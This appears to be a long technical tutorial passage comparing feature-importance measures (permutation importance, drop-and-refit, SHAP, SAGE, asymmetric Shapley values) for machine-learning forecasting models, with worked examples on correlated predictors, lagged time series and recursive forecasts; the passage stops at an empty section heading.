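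Another approach is to drop the first predictor and retrain the model without it. Given $X_2$, the expected value of $X_1$ is $0.9X_2$, so the best new model is $1.9x_2$. The error rises by the variance of the part of $X_1$ that $X_2$ does not predict, which is $1-0.9^2=0.19$.

The marginal SHAP value of the first predictor is $x_1$ by the linear formula. The mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\approx0.80$.

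| Measure | Score of either predictor | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 2.0 | How much worse would this model do with random values of the predictor? |
| Drop and refit | 0.19 | How much worse would a new model do without the predictor? |
| Mean absolute marginal SHAP value | 0.80 | How far does the predictor typically move this model's forecast? |

The first two scores are in squared units and the third is in the units of the forecast, so their sizes are not directly comparable. We can still compare how they respond to correlation. If the correlation rose to 0.99, the drop-and-refit score would fall to 0.02 and the other two would stay the same.

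Removing both predictors raises the error by 3.8, twenty times the increase from removing either one alone. A low drop-and-refit score for each predictor therefore does not mean that the forecaster can drop both.

Fisher and colleagues object that drop and refit compares two models, so it does not measure how much either relies on the predictor. They call what it measures "algorithm reliance". They also stress that equally good models can rely on different predictors. If the noise has variance 1, the correct model has an error of 1, while $1.9x_1$ and $1.9x_2$ each have an error of 1.19. Model reliance on the first predictor is 3 for the correct model, 7.1 for $1.9x_1$ and 1 for $1.9x_2$. They therefore propose reporting the range of reliance among models whose error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's.

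SHAP rankings vary between good models for the same reason. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) compares 50 models trained on a breast cancer dataset. Two measurements of tumour size with a correlation of 0.98 swapped places in the SHAP ranking 48 percent of the time, so their order in any one model is close to random.

The two measures can also disagree about a single model. For the decision tree in Valensky and Mohaghegh's S&P 500 study, SHAP ranked the closing price first, while permutation importance gave 89 percent of the total importance to the adjusted closing price. These two prices should be practically identical for a share index.

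### Why shuffling forces a model to extrapolate

In the linear example, shuffling one predictor pairs some of its high values with low values of the other, which almost never happens in the data. This is harmless there because the model's formula is correct everywhere. A flexible model has learned nothing about such combinations, so its output for them depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the effect with ten predictors, each uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and an outcome that was their weighted sum plus a little noise. The first five predictors had a weight of 1, and the others had weights of 0, 0.5, 0.8, 1.2 and 1.5. Only the first two predictors were correlated. With 2,000 observations and no correlation, permutation importance ranked the predictors correctly for random forests, neural networks and linear models. With a correlation parameter of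 0.9, the forests and networks ranked the first two above the other three with the same weight, and often above the one with a weight of 1.2. The ranking for linear models did not change.

A smaller experiment shows how this happens in a forest. The outcome depends only on $x_1$, and $x_2$ is correlated with it. Near the data, the forest's output follows $x_1$. The training data contain no points with high $x_1$ and low $x_2$, so for such points each tree predicts an average from training points where both predictors are high or from points where both are low. Changing $x_2$ can therefore change the output, and shuffling makes $x_2$ look important. Neural networks fail in a different way. When a hundred were trained on such data, their predictions agreed where there were observations but diverged elsewhere.

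Hooker and Mentch recommend three kinds of alternative:

- Conditional permutation draws new values of the predictor from its distribution given the other predictors. In the linear example the error rises by 0.38, twice the variance of the part that $X_2$ does not predict. The forecaster has to model how the predictors depend on each other.
- Drop and refit needs no such model but requires retraining.
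- Shuffle and refit trains a new model on the shuffled data, which keeps the number of predictors the same and makes the two models easier to compare statistically.

In the simulation, these alternatives ranked the predictors in the same order for all three kinds of model, and the first two predictors became less important as the correlation between them rose. The journal version, *Unrestricted permutation forces extrapolation* (2021), written with Zhou, likewise recommends measuring how performance changes after muting a predictor's effect.

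In a forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 predictors, temperature ranked high with ordinary shuffling but low when the forest was refit after the shuffle. The dataset also contains a "feels like" temperature, which can replace the measured one, so the low rank does not mean that weather has no effect on rentals.

In *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) reran the ten-predictor simulation. They converted each predictor to a normal scale, predicted it from the others, and shuffled only the prediction errors. This nearly reproduced the theoretical scores for linear models and neural networks, with more variation for forests. This time, ordinary shuffling raised the importance of the correlated pair only for the forests, so the bias in neural networks seems to depend on how well they have learned the true function.

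The two studies also disagree about what importance should mean, which no experiment can settle. Hooker and Mentch judge the ranking in their main simulation by the model's weights, so the unchanged ranking for linear models counts as correct. Borgonovo and colleagues want to measure the information that a predictor shares with no other. By this standard, the importance of each correlated predictor should fall from 0.167 to 0.033, below that of a predictor with half the weight. Ordinary shuffling is then wrong even for a linear model.

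*TRIP* (2025) provides a statistical test to detect permutation scores distorted by extrapolation. *Faithful and Interpretable Explanations for Complex Ensemble Time Series Forecasts* (Zhao and Ma, 2025) reports unstable and inconsistent results from permutation importance on an automatically built forecasting ensemble, but describes these tests as preliminary. Another option for lagged predictors is to shuffle whole blocks of time, which the next section covers.

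### Marginal SHAP has the same fault

Like permutation importance, marginal SHAP runs the model on off-distribution inputs. It replaces every possible set of predictors, while permutation importance replaces one predictor at a time.

In the example of the two thermometers that always agree, the models $x_1$ and $11x_1-10x_2$ make identical forecasts on all real data but have different marginal SHAP values. Their permutation importances also differ. If the outcome equals the reading, shuffling the first thermometer's readings raises the squared error by 0.5 for the first model and by 60.5 for the second.

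Borgonovo and colleagues found an extreme case in a linear regression with interactions, trained on Boston house prices. The model predicted a price of $6,000 for a house worth $8,800, but the SHAP value of the house's property tax rate was $448,000. To calculate that SHAP value, the software had run the model on combinations of predictor values that produced predictions as low as minus $1 million.

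Extrapolation had little effect overall on a random forest and a neural network trained on the same data. The effect on the forest was limited because its output is an average of training outcomes and cannot fall outside their range. Tree ensembles can still give wrong forecasts for days that could not occur, but not absurdly large ones.

A model's developer can also exploit this fault to hide discrimination. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues built models that discriminate on real cases but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates, so the explanations make the models look fair.

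Unlike conditional SHAP, conditional permutation always gives zero to predictors the model never uses, because changing their values leaves every forecast as it was.

### SAGE: Shapley values for accuracy

Shapley values can also divide a model's accuracy instead of its forecasts. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, propose SAGE (Shapley additive global importance), which does this for a whole dataset. Let $f_S(x_S)=\mathbb{E}[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S]$ be the expected forecast given the predictors in $S$. The value of a coalition is the amount by which these predictors reduce the loss, compared with always forecasting the average:

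$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,\mathbb{E}[f(X)])\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[L(Y,f_S(X_S))\big].$$

In the linear example, one predictor alone reduces the squared error by $1.9^2=3.61$, and both together reduce it by 3.8. A predictor therefore contributes 3.61 if it is added first and 0.19 if it is added second. SAGE averages over all orders, which gives each predictor a value of 1.9. Drop and refit gives each a score of 0.19, because it counts only what a predictor contributes when all the others are already in the model.

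SAGE also splits each interaction between the features involved instead of counting it twice. In the demand model, temperature gets 237.5 squared megawatts and weekday gets 112.5, which add up to the 350 the model explains.

By the linearity axiom, SAGE values are the averages of SHAP values computed for the loss on each observation. These SHAP values show, for example, how much temperature reduced or increased the error on a particular day. Covert and colleagues estimated the averages directly, which took 100 to 10,000 times fewer model evaluations than explaining every observation separately.

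The column of random numbers from the overfitting example has a SAGE value of −2,500 squared megawatts on new data. The negative value means that the column makes the forecasts worse, which permutation importance did not show. As with permutation importance, the result depends on which data are used. *LLpowershap* (2024) found that loss-based Shapley values for noise predictors were lower on test data than on training data.

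To test SAGE, Covert and colleagues retrained models on several thousand subsets of predictors and measured how well each subset's total importance correlated with the model's accuracy. For bicycle demand, the correlation was 0.982 for SAGE and 0.980 for permutation importance. The two methods' correlations were similarly close on the other four datasets, so this experiment is weak evidence for preferring SAGE. Drop and refit did much worse when there were many overlapping predictors, with a correlation of −0.45 for images of handwritten digits.

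In another experiment, the month was shifted by one in the test data of a bank marketing model, and the month's SAGE value fell sharply. A forecaster could use the same check to find an incorrectly encoded input.

SAGE also requires a choice between marginal and conditional expectations. Its definition is conditional, but its standard algorithm samples absent predictors from their marginal distribution, which again creates off-distribution inputs. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) criticizes the conditional version because it gives most predictors a nonzero score and, like conditional SHAP, can credit unused predictors.

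*Autorelevance function and other feature relevance measures for univariate time series* (Cardenas, Arjona and Delicado, 2026) applies the same idea to lags. In its simulation, the series depended on its values one and three steps earlier but not directly on the value two steps earlier. Lags 1 and 3 received the largest shares of the accuracy for both a classical time series model and a recurrent neural network.

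### Choosing a measure

| Task | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| Describe which predictors move a model's forecasts | Mean absolute SHAP value |
| Find the inputs on which a deployed model's accuracy depends | Permutation importance on held-out data, or conditional permutation if predictors are strongly correlated |
| Decide whether to keep paying for a data source | Drop and refit, removing all of the source's columns together |
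| Divide a model's accuracy among its predictors | SAGE on held-out data |

Shuffling is often not the best way to test what happens when a weather feed fails. If the feed tends to get stuck at its last reading, the most relevant test is to hold the temperature column at its last reading and measure the forecast error.

None of these scores is a ready-made rule for selecting predictors, a point Sarpong and Commey make about global Shapley scores in particular. A later section discusses selection. Shapley scores also depend on the game used to define them. *$\phi$-Table* (2025) ranked a neural network's predictors with six Shapley-based methods, including marginal SHAP, conditional SHAP and SAGE, and the top five differed noticeably between some of the methods.

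Reporting both measures can be more useful than choosing one. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) uses permutation importance, with 30 shuffles per predictor, to measure how much each predictor contributes to accuracy on new data, and SHAP to show the size and direction of its effect on the predictions. If a predictor in a demand model had a large SHAP score but almost no permutation importance on held-out data, it would be worth refitting the model without it.

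## What changes when the predictors are lags of a time series

Most inputs to a load forecasting model are past values of the load. In the TransnetBW study, these lags received almost 90% of the attributions. Neighbouring lags are usually strongly correlated, so the choice between marginal and conditional SHAP is especially important. The lags also have a fixed order, which ordinary Shapley values do not use.

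### Histories that could not have happened

KernelSHAP assumes that predictors are independent. *Feature Importance for Time Series Data* (Villani, Lockhart and Magazzeni, 2022) points out that this assumption rarely holds for time series, whose values are often correlated with their own past values (autocorrelation).

Suppose a grid carried 9,000 megawatts at 6 pm on a January day and 8,900 an hour earlier. To evaluate the model with the 6 pm value but without the 5 pm value, marginal SHAP may replace the 8,900 with 4,200 megawatts from a night in June. The model then forecasts from a history in which demand more than doubled within an hour.

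A history with more lags has more places where it can switch between values from the date being explained and values from the background date. When permutation sampling adds 24 hourly lags in random order, the resulting histories switch between the two dates about eight times on average.

Marginal SHAP can build histories that the series would rarely produce. Suppose a series is normally distributed with a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a one-step autocorrelation of 0.9. If the latest value is 2, the value before it averages 1.8 and lies between 0.95 and 2.65 in 95 percent of cases. Marginal SHAP draws the earlier value from the whole series, and about five out of six draws fall outside that range.

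Cardenas and colleagues replace an absent lag with the model's own one-step forecast of it. This keeps the history smooth, and in their tests it gave more stable results than predicting the lag with a linear regression. But if the model forecasts poorly, the replacement will be poor too. A model that always repeats the latest value would fill a gap after a 2 with another 2, even if the expected value is 1.8.

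### Three answers for two lags

That simple model forecasts that the next value will equal the latest one and ignores the value before it. Both lags are 2, so the forecast is 2. The average forecast is 0, so SHAP divides a difference of 2 between the lags.

In both games, the latest lag alone is worth 2, and the two lags together are also worth 2. The older lag alone is worth 0 in the marginal game, because the model doesn't use it, but $0.9\cdot2=1.8$ in the conditional game, because that is the expected latest value after an older value of 2.

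A third method also uses conditional expectations but adds the lags only in chronological order, oldest first:

| Method | Share of the latest lag | Share of the older lag |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12(2-0)=2$ | $\tfrac12\cdot0+\tfrac12(2-2)=0$ |
| Conditional SHAP | $\tfrac12\cdot2+\tfrac12(2-1.8)=1.1$ | $\tfrac12\cdot1.8+\tfrac12(2-2)=0.9$ |
| Oldest first | $2-1.8=0.2$ | $1.8$ |

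Marginal SHAP describes the model's formula. Editing the older value in the input file doesn't change the forecast, so marginal SHAP gives that value a share of 0. This is the right answer for someone looking for a bug in the data pipeline.

Conditional SHAP measures how informative each lag is about the forecast, averaged over the two possible orders of learning them. The older lag gets almost half the credit because it nearly determines the latest one.

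The oldest-first shares show how expectations changed as the data arrived. After the older value, an observer would have expected a forecast of 1.8, and the latest value raised this by 0.2. If the older value had been 2.5, the observer would have expected 2.25. The latest value of 2, though well above average, would then get a share of −0.25 because it was lower than expected.

Including more lags changes the last two answers. Suppose the series depends on its past only through the latest value, so that the autocorrelation at two steps is 0.81, and add a third lag that also equals 2:

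| Method | Latest lag | Second lag | Third lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal SHAP | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.83 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Oldest first | 0.2 | 0.18 | 1.62 |

The model and its forecast are unchanged, but conditional SHAP spreads the credit over one more unused lag, much as it did with the second humidity sensor. In the oldest-first calculation, the oldest lag in the window gets credit for everything that happened before the window began. With 24 lags all equal to 2, that lag would get only 0.18.

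### Shapley values in the order of time

The oldest-first shares are an example of asymmetric Shapley values, which Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, introduced to machine learning from game theory. They replace the equal weights on all joining orders with weights $w(\pi)$ that the user chooses and that sum to 1:

$$\phi_i^{(w)}(v)=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\Big[v\big(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}\big)-v\big(P_i^{\pi}\big)\Big].$$

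The shares still satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, but generally not symmetry. Frye and colleagues argue that symmetry is unsuitable when one predictor determines another. Symmetry then requires equal shares because the two carry the same information, but a user may want to credit only the one that came first.

For a time series, they give the chronological order a weight of 1 and every other order a weight of 0. The share of time step $t$ is then

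$$\phi_t=v(\{1,\dots,t\})-v(\{1,\dots,t-1\}).$$

This also reduces the computation. For 24 lags, it requires computing 25 coalition values instead of about 16.8 million. For two series with 24 hourly lags each, and no fixed order between values from the same hour, it requires 73 instead of 281 trillion. The forecaster still has to estimate a conditional expectation for each coalition.

Fixing part of the order can also make exact computation feasible in other cases. As mentioned earlier, exact conditional SHAP values can be intractable when all the other predictors depend on one common variable. *Beyond Shapley* (Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola, 2026) shows that if the common variable always joins first, asymmetric values for a decision tree can be computed in polynomial time.

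Frye and colleagues tested the time-ordered version on a classification task in 2019. They trained a recurrent neural network to detect epileptic seizures from one-second recordings of brain activity (EEG), each with 178 time steps. They then divided the model's accuracy, measured as the average probability it gave the correct class, among the time steps. The time-ordered shares fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, while ordinary Shapley values varied by less than a factor of ten over the whole recording.

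The ordinary values in the comparison were marginal and the time-ordered ones conditional, so some of the difference may come from the value function rather than the time ordering. A second test supports the time-ordered shares more directly. For each $t$, Frye and colleagues trained a separate classifier on the first $t$ steps, and its accuracy closely matched the sum of the first $t$ shares.

The first 25 steps got most of the credit because they were added first, and the rest provided little new information. Each recording is an arbitrary second of continuous brain activity, so no part of it is systematically more informative. Adding the steps in reverse would presumably have moved the credit to the end of the recording.

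### How much the order decides

*Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (Kelen, Petreczky and colleagues, 2023) studies this dependence on the order using the outcome $(2X_1+2X_2)^2$, where the two predictors are independent and standard normal. The predictors play identical roles and together explain a variance of 128, but if $X_1$ always joins first, it gets 32 and $X_2$ gets 96. If the outcome is the product $X_1X_2$, the predictor that joins second gets all of the variance.

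People usually fix the order so that the first predictor gets the credit for information it shares with later ones. That works for redundant predictors, such as neighbouring lags. But when predictors interact, their joint effect appears only after the last of them has joined, so the last one gets all the credit for it, which is the opposite of what people wanted. Nonlinear forecasting models can contain both redundancy and interactions, and the shares don't show which one produced them.

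Kelen and colleagues conclude that asymmetric Shapley values are not always reliable for finding root causes. They recommend using them with generalized additive models, which add up a separate curve for each predictor and so exclude the interactions that cause the problem. This restriction would make a demand model somewhat less accurate if heat matters more on weekdays.

The order also mattered when Jullum and colleagues explained a single trained model of daily bicycle rentals in several ways. In the asymmetric versions, the long-term trend joined first, then the season, then the weather. One of the season variables often received a large attribution, and temperature received almost none. In the symmetric versions, temperature received more, and the attribution to that season variable was close to zero.

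*Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with US bank stress tests and forecasts of loan losses, where analysts explain why a new forecast differs from an old one by replacing the inputs one at a time. Any order accounts for the whole difference, but in a nonlinear system the order can change the amount assigned to each input. The paper treats this dependence on order as a fault and removes it by averaging over all orders, which gives the ordinary Shapley value.

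Averaging over orders makes sense when the order is arbitrary, as it often is for a bank's inputs. For lags, two orders are useful in practice. When the shares divide accuracy, as in the EEG test, adding the oldest lag first shows how much each newer observation contributes, which helps to decide whether to pay for faster data delivery. Adding the latest lag first shows how much the model gains from a longer history. In the two-lag example, this second order gives 2 and 0, so one lag is enough.

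Predictors other than lags are harder to place in the causal order. The calendar is known years in advance, so holidays could reasonably come before every lag, and they would then get credit for the low load they caused on earlier days. Frye and colleagues warn that a wrong causal order cancels the method's benefits.

### Single lags and groups of lags

Retraining can reverse the ranking of two lags while hardly changing the forecasts. Suppose one training run produces the model $0.5x_1+0.4x_2$, where $x_1$ is the latest lag, and a second run on slightly different data produces $0.4x_1+0.5x_2$. For the standardised series, their forecasts typically differ by less than 0.05. When both lags are 2, the marginal SHAP values sum to 1.8 in both models, but they are 1.0 and 0.8 in the first and 0.8 and 1.0 in the second.

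Pizarroso Gonzalo (*Collinearity-aware Explainability for Time-series Forecasting*, 2026) measured this instability on synthetic series whose true drivers were known. The study tested a random forest, an LSTM (a recurrent neural network) and a transformer similar to Informer, which is designed for long series. In all three, SHAP rankings of single lags were unstable after small refits.

Pizarroso Gonzalo then treated blocks of lags as single players. The rankings became much more stable, with the rank correlation between refits rising by as much as 0.23 for tree models, though typical gains were smaller. The lists of top-ranked predictors also overlapped more.

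Greater stability alone does not show that the group rankings are right, because if retraining mostly moves credit between neighbouring lags, any sum over those lags will be steadier. The study's ablation tests, which removed inputs and measured the loss in performance, are better evidence. Removing a handful of the top-ranked single lags barely changed the AUROC, which measures how well a model separates two classes, but removing the whole group of lags for a true driver caused a large loss in performance.

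Single lags could be dropped because their neighbours carried much the same information. So if removing lag 24 from a load model doesn't reduce accuracy, that doesn't show that yesterday's load is unimportant, since lags 23 and 25 are still there. Grouping may help less on real data than on synthetic series, because the groups can also be correlated. For example, yesterday's load resembles the load on the same day last week.

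Grouping lags before calculating SHAP values can give a different result from adding up their separate values afterwards. Suppose a model adds 6 megawatts to its forecast only when the day is a weekday and load was high in both of the previous two hours. If the two lags and the weekday indicator are three separate players, each gets 2 megawatts, so the lags get 4 together. If the two lags form one player, they get 3 together and the weekday indicator gets 3.

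Long histories are another reason to group lags. Villani and colleagues report that KernelSHAP fails for long input windows because its weights become too small for the computer to represent. With a little over a thousand separate lags, the weight of a medium-sized coalition is below about $10^{-308}$, the limit of ordinary floating-point precision. The forecasting function in *shapr* groups all lags of a variable by default.

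### Shuffling blocks of time

Permutation importance has a similar problem with time series. Ordinary shuffling replaces each hour's value with one from a random hour, which turns a smooth temperature record into noise. Blocked permutation cuts the record into blocks, such as whole days or weeks, and shuffles the blocks while keeping the order within each.

Blocks of whole days also preserve the time of day. At 3 pm the model still receives an afternoon temperature, but from another date. The score then leaves out whatever the predictor contributes merely by following the daily cycle.

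This can reverse a ranking. Suppose a correct linear model uses solar irradiance and temperature, both with a coefficient of 1. Irradiance has a variance of 1.0, of which 0.8 comes from an identical cycle every day. Temperature has a variance of 0.8, of which 0.2 comes from such a cycle. Shuffling a predictor raises the squared error by twice the variance that the shuffle disrupts:

| Predictor | Ordinary shuffling | Shuffling whole days |
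|---|---|---|
| Solar irradiance | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| Temperature | 1.6 | 1.2 |

Pizarroso Gonzalo found that blocked permutation gave more conservative and more reliable estimates than ordinary permutation, and that it could change the ranking of drivers in seasonal series. Which version is better depends on the question. Ordinary permutation also measures how much a predictor helps by indicating the time of day, which matters if the model has no other input that does so.

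Permuting a lag in blocks can still create impossible histories. If a forecaster shuffles weeks of lag 1 but leaves lag 2 in place, each input combines a lag 1 value from one part of the series with a lag 2 value from another. Blocked permutation works best with grouped lags, because all lags of the series have to move together to avoid this mismatch.

### When the average keeps moving

SHAP values compare a forecast with the background data, and in a series with a trend, the average of those data depends on the period. Suppose a model forecasts tomorrow's demand in megawatts as

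$$f(L,T)=40+0.9L+5T,$$

where $L$ is today's demand and $T$ is tomorrow's temperature in °C. Demand has grown for years. Today's demand is 1,250 megawatts and tomorrow will be 25 °C, so the forecast is 1,290. Four reasonable background periods give four explanations:

| Background period | Average demand | Average temperature | Base value | Share of demand | Share of temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
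| Last five years | 1,000 | 12 °C | 1,000 | +225 | +65 |
| Last 12 months | 1,150 | 12 °C | 1,135 | +90 | +65 |
| Last 30 days | 1,200 | 22 °C | 1,230 | +45 | +15 |
| Same month last year | 1,100 | 27 °C | 1,165 | +135 | −10 |

Each row adds up to 1,290. The five-year background shows that the forecast is higher than it used to be mostly because of growth. The 30-day background shows why it is higher than it has been lately. The same month last year was even hotter, so in that comparison temperature lowers the forecast.

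Trends can also mislead someone who tracks SHAP values over time. If average demand grows by 10 megawatts a month and the background stays fixed, the average SHAP value of lagged demand rises by 9 megawatts a month. On a monitoring chart, the model would appear to rely more and more on past demand, although the coefficient on lagged demand never changed.

A sudden change of level causes more trouble. Suppose daily demand was steady at 1,000 megawatts until a factory opened, and has been steady at 1,400 since. The model adds half of the latest change to the latest value, so $f=1.5L_1-0.5L_2$, where $L_1$ is the latest value and $L_2$ the one before. Today both lags are 1,400, so the forecast is also 1,400.

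If half the background data comes from before the factory opened, the base value is 1,200 megawatts, a level demand has never been at. The latest lag gets +300 and the older one −100. These large, opposing attributions arise because marginal SHAP combines 1,400 from one period with 1,000 from the other, a jump that happened only once, on the day the factory opened. If the background data all comes from after the opening, both attributions are 0, which better describes an ordinary day.

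Few studies have examined background data for time series. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) found only small differences between a background of zeros and an average series. In the few cases with a substantial difference, the average did better. Random samples from the training data were slightly better still but took much longer to compute. These were classification tasks, so we can infer little from them about forecasts of a series that keeps growing.

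*Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data* (2025) selects background observations that resemble the period to be explained. This avoids comparing a summer afternoon with winter nights, but it removes credit for anything the similar periods have in common. If they were all hot, heat will get little credit for high consumption. The method is therefore better at explaining why one hour was unusual than why demand is high this week.

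A background sample drawn from a short recent period can also be too small. With an autocorrelation of 0.9, a hundred consecutive values give an estimate of the average about as precise as six independent values would. A forecaster who wants to compare predictions with current conditions has to weigh this noise against the bias from including older data.

### Forecasts built on earlier forecasts

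A model can forecast several steps ahead in two ways. A direct model has a separate output for each horizon. A recursive model forecasts one step, adds this forecast to the history as if it were an observation, and repeats.

With a latest value of 2 and an older value of 1, both measured from the mean, the one-step model $0.5x_1+0.4x_2$ from earlier gives a first forecast of 1.4 and a second forecast of $0.5\cdot1.4+0.4\cdot2=1.5$. Explaining only the second run of the model would attribute 0.7 to the first forecast and 0.8 to the latest observation. But the first forecast is not an observation, so almost half of the result would remain unexplained.

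The solution is to treat the whole recursion as one function of the observed values. Substituting the first forecast gives $0.65x_1+0.2x_2$ for the second step. The linear formula for marginal SHAP, which Villani and colleagues also derive for several time series models, then gives these shares:

| Steps ahead | Forecast | Share of the latest value | Share of the older value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
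| 2 | 1.50 | 1.30 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.26 |

In a linear model, one can also get these numbers by passing the first forecast's 0.7 back to the two observations in proportion to their shares in it. This shortcut fails for nonlinear models. Suppose a model multiplies its two lags, the latest observation is 2, the older one is 1, and the baseline is zero for both. The first forecast is 2 and the second is $2\cdot2=4$. Passing the shares back assigns 3 to the latest observation and 1 to the older one. The correct shares are 2 and 2, because setting either observation to zero makes the second forecast zero. For a nonlinear model, the software therefore has to rerun the whole recursion for every coalition.

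Recursive forecasting can also amplify the effect of impossible histories. In the factory example, combining a latest value of 1,400 with an older value of 1,000 gives forecasts of 1,600, 1,700 and 1,750 megawatts for the next three days. With the mixed background, the latest value's share goes from +300 one day ahead to +375 three days ahead, and the older value's share goes from −100 to −175. The actual forecast is 1,400 on all three days.

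Jullum and colleagues give a real example with a linear model of daily temperature that uses the two latest days. They compare each forecast with the series average of 15.3 °C. For one starting date, the forecasts and conditional shares were:

| Days ahead | Forecast (°C) | Share of the latest day | Share of the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.65 | −5.98 | −4.67 |
| 2 | 5.31 | −5.62 | −4.37 |
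| 3 | 5.92 | −5.28 | −4.10 |

Both shares shrink by about 6 percent a day as the forecast returns towards the average. Because the values are conditional, some of the earlier day's share may reflect only its similarity to the latest day. Jullum and colleagues also mention using the last observation as the base value. The shares would then explain why the forecast differs from today's temperature.

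External predictors can become more important at longer forecast horizons. When Jullum and colleagues added wind speed to the temperature model, wind speed's attribution doubled from −1.05 °C one day ahead to −2.11 °C two days ahead, possibly because the model uses wind speeds for the forecast days as well as past ones, so the second forecast depends on more wind speed values.

A single score per predictor hides differences across lags and horizons, a limitation *TempShap* also describes. Averaging attributions by lag number is particularly misleading for a recursive model. One step ahead, lag 1 is the latest observation, but two steps ahead, lag 1 is the model's own first forecast and the latest observation is lag 2. Labelling attributions by date, such as "load at 6 pm on Tuesday", keeps each one attached to the same observation at every horizon.

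## Shapley methods designed for forecasting models

Researchers have published a number of Shapley methods for time series since 2021, and many show when in the input history a predictor mattered. The methods differ in what they treat as players, how they fill in absent values and what quantity they divide among the players.

### Players, absent values and payoffs

The players can be whole predictors, stretches of time, groups of predictors, or single cells, where a cell is one predictor at one lag. A day of hourly data on 14 predictors has 336 cells. Zhao and colleagues summarize the players in earlier methods. TimeSHAP (2021) can use predictors, time steps or cells. WindowSHAP (2023) uses windows of neighbouring time steps. ShaTS (2025) treats each predictor over a segment of time as a player, and GroupSegment-SHAP (2026) treats each group of predictors over a segment as a player.

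Most of these methods replace absent values with averages or values from background data. SHAPformer, the forecasting model in *Explainable time-series forecasting with sampling-free SHAP for Transformers*, needs no replacements because its developers trained it to forecast with some inputs missing. *TsSHAP* (Raykar, Jati and colleagues, 2023) explains a tree ensemble that imitates the forecaster, so TreeSHAP handles the absent values.

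These methods usually divide the forecast among the players. TempShap and the lag-relevance measure of Cardenas and colleagues instead divide the model's accuracy, as SAGE does.

| Method | Players | Absent values | What the players divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSHAP | Predictors, time steps or cells | Averages | Prediction |
| WindowSHAP | Windows of time | Background samples or fixed values | Prediction |
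| TsSHAP | Lags, rolling averages, calendar variables and others | Left to TreeSHAP | Forecast of an imitation model |
| SHAPformer | Single days of past load, whole outside predictors | No replacement needed | Forecast |
| Lag relevance | Lags of one series | The model's own forecasts | Reduction in squared error |
| TempShap | Cells | Averages | Reduction in squared error |

### What each kind of player can locate

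Suppose a demand forecast depends heavily on the temperature six hours ago. If each player is a whole predictor, the explanation can identify temperature but not the hour. If each player is a window of time, it can identify the right part of the day but not temperature. A player that covers temperature from four to eight hours ago identifies the predictor and narrows the time to within a few hours. If temperature and humidity belong to one group, the explanation cannot separate them. Identifying one predictor at one hour requires using individual cells as players.

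Zhao and colleagues tested this on artificial data with eight predictors and 24 time steps, which they numbered from 0 for the oldest. The outcome depended on one predictor at steps 8 to 10 and on another at steps 16 to 18. The table shows whether each method ranked these two predictors first and where it placed the centre of each one's influence:

| Method | Found both predictors | Centre of the first (true value 9) | Centre of the second (true value 17) |
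|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values of whole predictors | Yes | – | – |
| WindowSHAP | No predictor ranking | – | – |
| GroupSegment-SHAP | No | 13.0 | 11.5 |
| PAX-TS | Yes | 9.4 | 15.2 |
| TempShap | Yes | 9.4 | 16.4 |

PAX-TS, which is not a Shapley method, changes small parts of the input and measures how the forecast responds. It did nearly as well as TempShap, and so did a simple version of permutation importance that shuffled one cell at a time. TempShap's success therefore comes mostly from working with cells rather than from the Shapley formula.

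Using individual cells as players makes sampling unavoidable, because the 336 cells form about $10^{101}$ coalitions, compared with 16,384 for 14 whole predictors. Neighbouring cells in real series also carry much the same information, which made rankings of single lags unstable in the experiments described in the previous section.

### Why cell shares do not add up to a predictor's share

Adding up temperature's cell shares to get a single number generally gives a different result from the share temperature would get in a game between whole predictors. In the previous section, grouping two lags likewise changed their total from 4 megawatts to 3.

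The whole-predictor game adds or removes temperature's entire history at once. The cell game also includes coalitions with only part of that history, and it splits each interaction equally among the cells involved. The two calculations agree if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each predictor's history, because then no interaction involves more than one predictor. They also agree for interactions that involve just one cell from each predictor.

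Both divisions are valid. The whole-predictor game suits questions about losing an entire weather feed, and the cell game suits questions about individual readings.

### Formulas for classical time series models

For linear models, no sampling is necessary. Villani and colleagues derive formulas for a family that ends with VARMAX, a linear model for several series at once:

$$y_t=\alpha+\sum_{w=1}^{P}A_w\,y_{t-w}+\sum_{w=1}^{Q}M_w\,\varepsilon_{t-w}+\sum_{w=1}^{L}B_w\,x_w+\varepsilon_t .$$

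Here $y_t$ contains the values of all the series at time $t$, and the $x_w$ are outside predictors. The shocks $\varepsilon$ are the parts of past values that the model could not have forecast. $A_w$, $M_w$ and $B_w$ are the coefficient matrices.

If the model has no past shocks, the share of series $j$'s value $w$ steps back in the forecast for series $k$ is

$$(A_w)_{kj}\,\big(y_{j,t-w}-y^{*}_{j,t-w}\big),$$

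where $y^{*}$ is the value that replaces an absent one. This is the familiar coefficient times distance. Villani and colleagues print only the coefficients with $k=j$, which leaves out the effect of one series on another.

Their treatment of shocks contains a more serious error. Nobody observes the shocks, so the forecaster has to work them out from past values. Villani and colleagues replace each shock with the change from one value to the next, which is not correct in general. Take the model $y_t=\varepsilon_t+0.5\,\varepsilon_{t-1}$. The last shock equals the last value minus half the shock before it, and repeating this substitution gives the forecast

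$$0.5\,y_{t-1}-0.25\,y_{t-2}+0.125\,y_{t-3}-\dots$$

Their substitution would give coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, and zero for earlier values. The SHAP values follow from the correct coefficients in the usual way.

### Time-consistent shares

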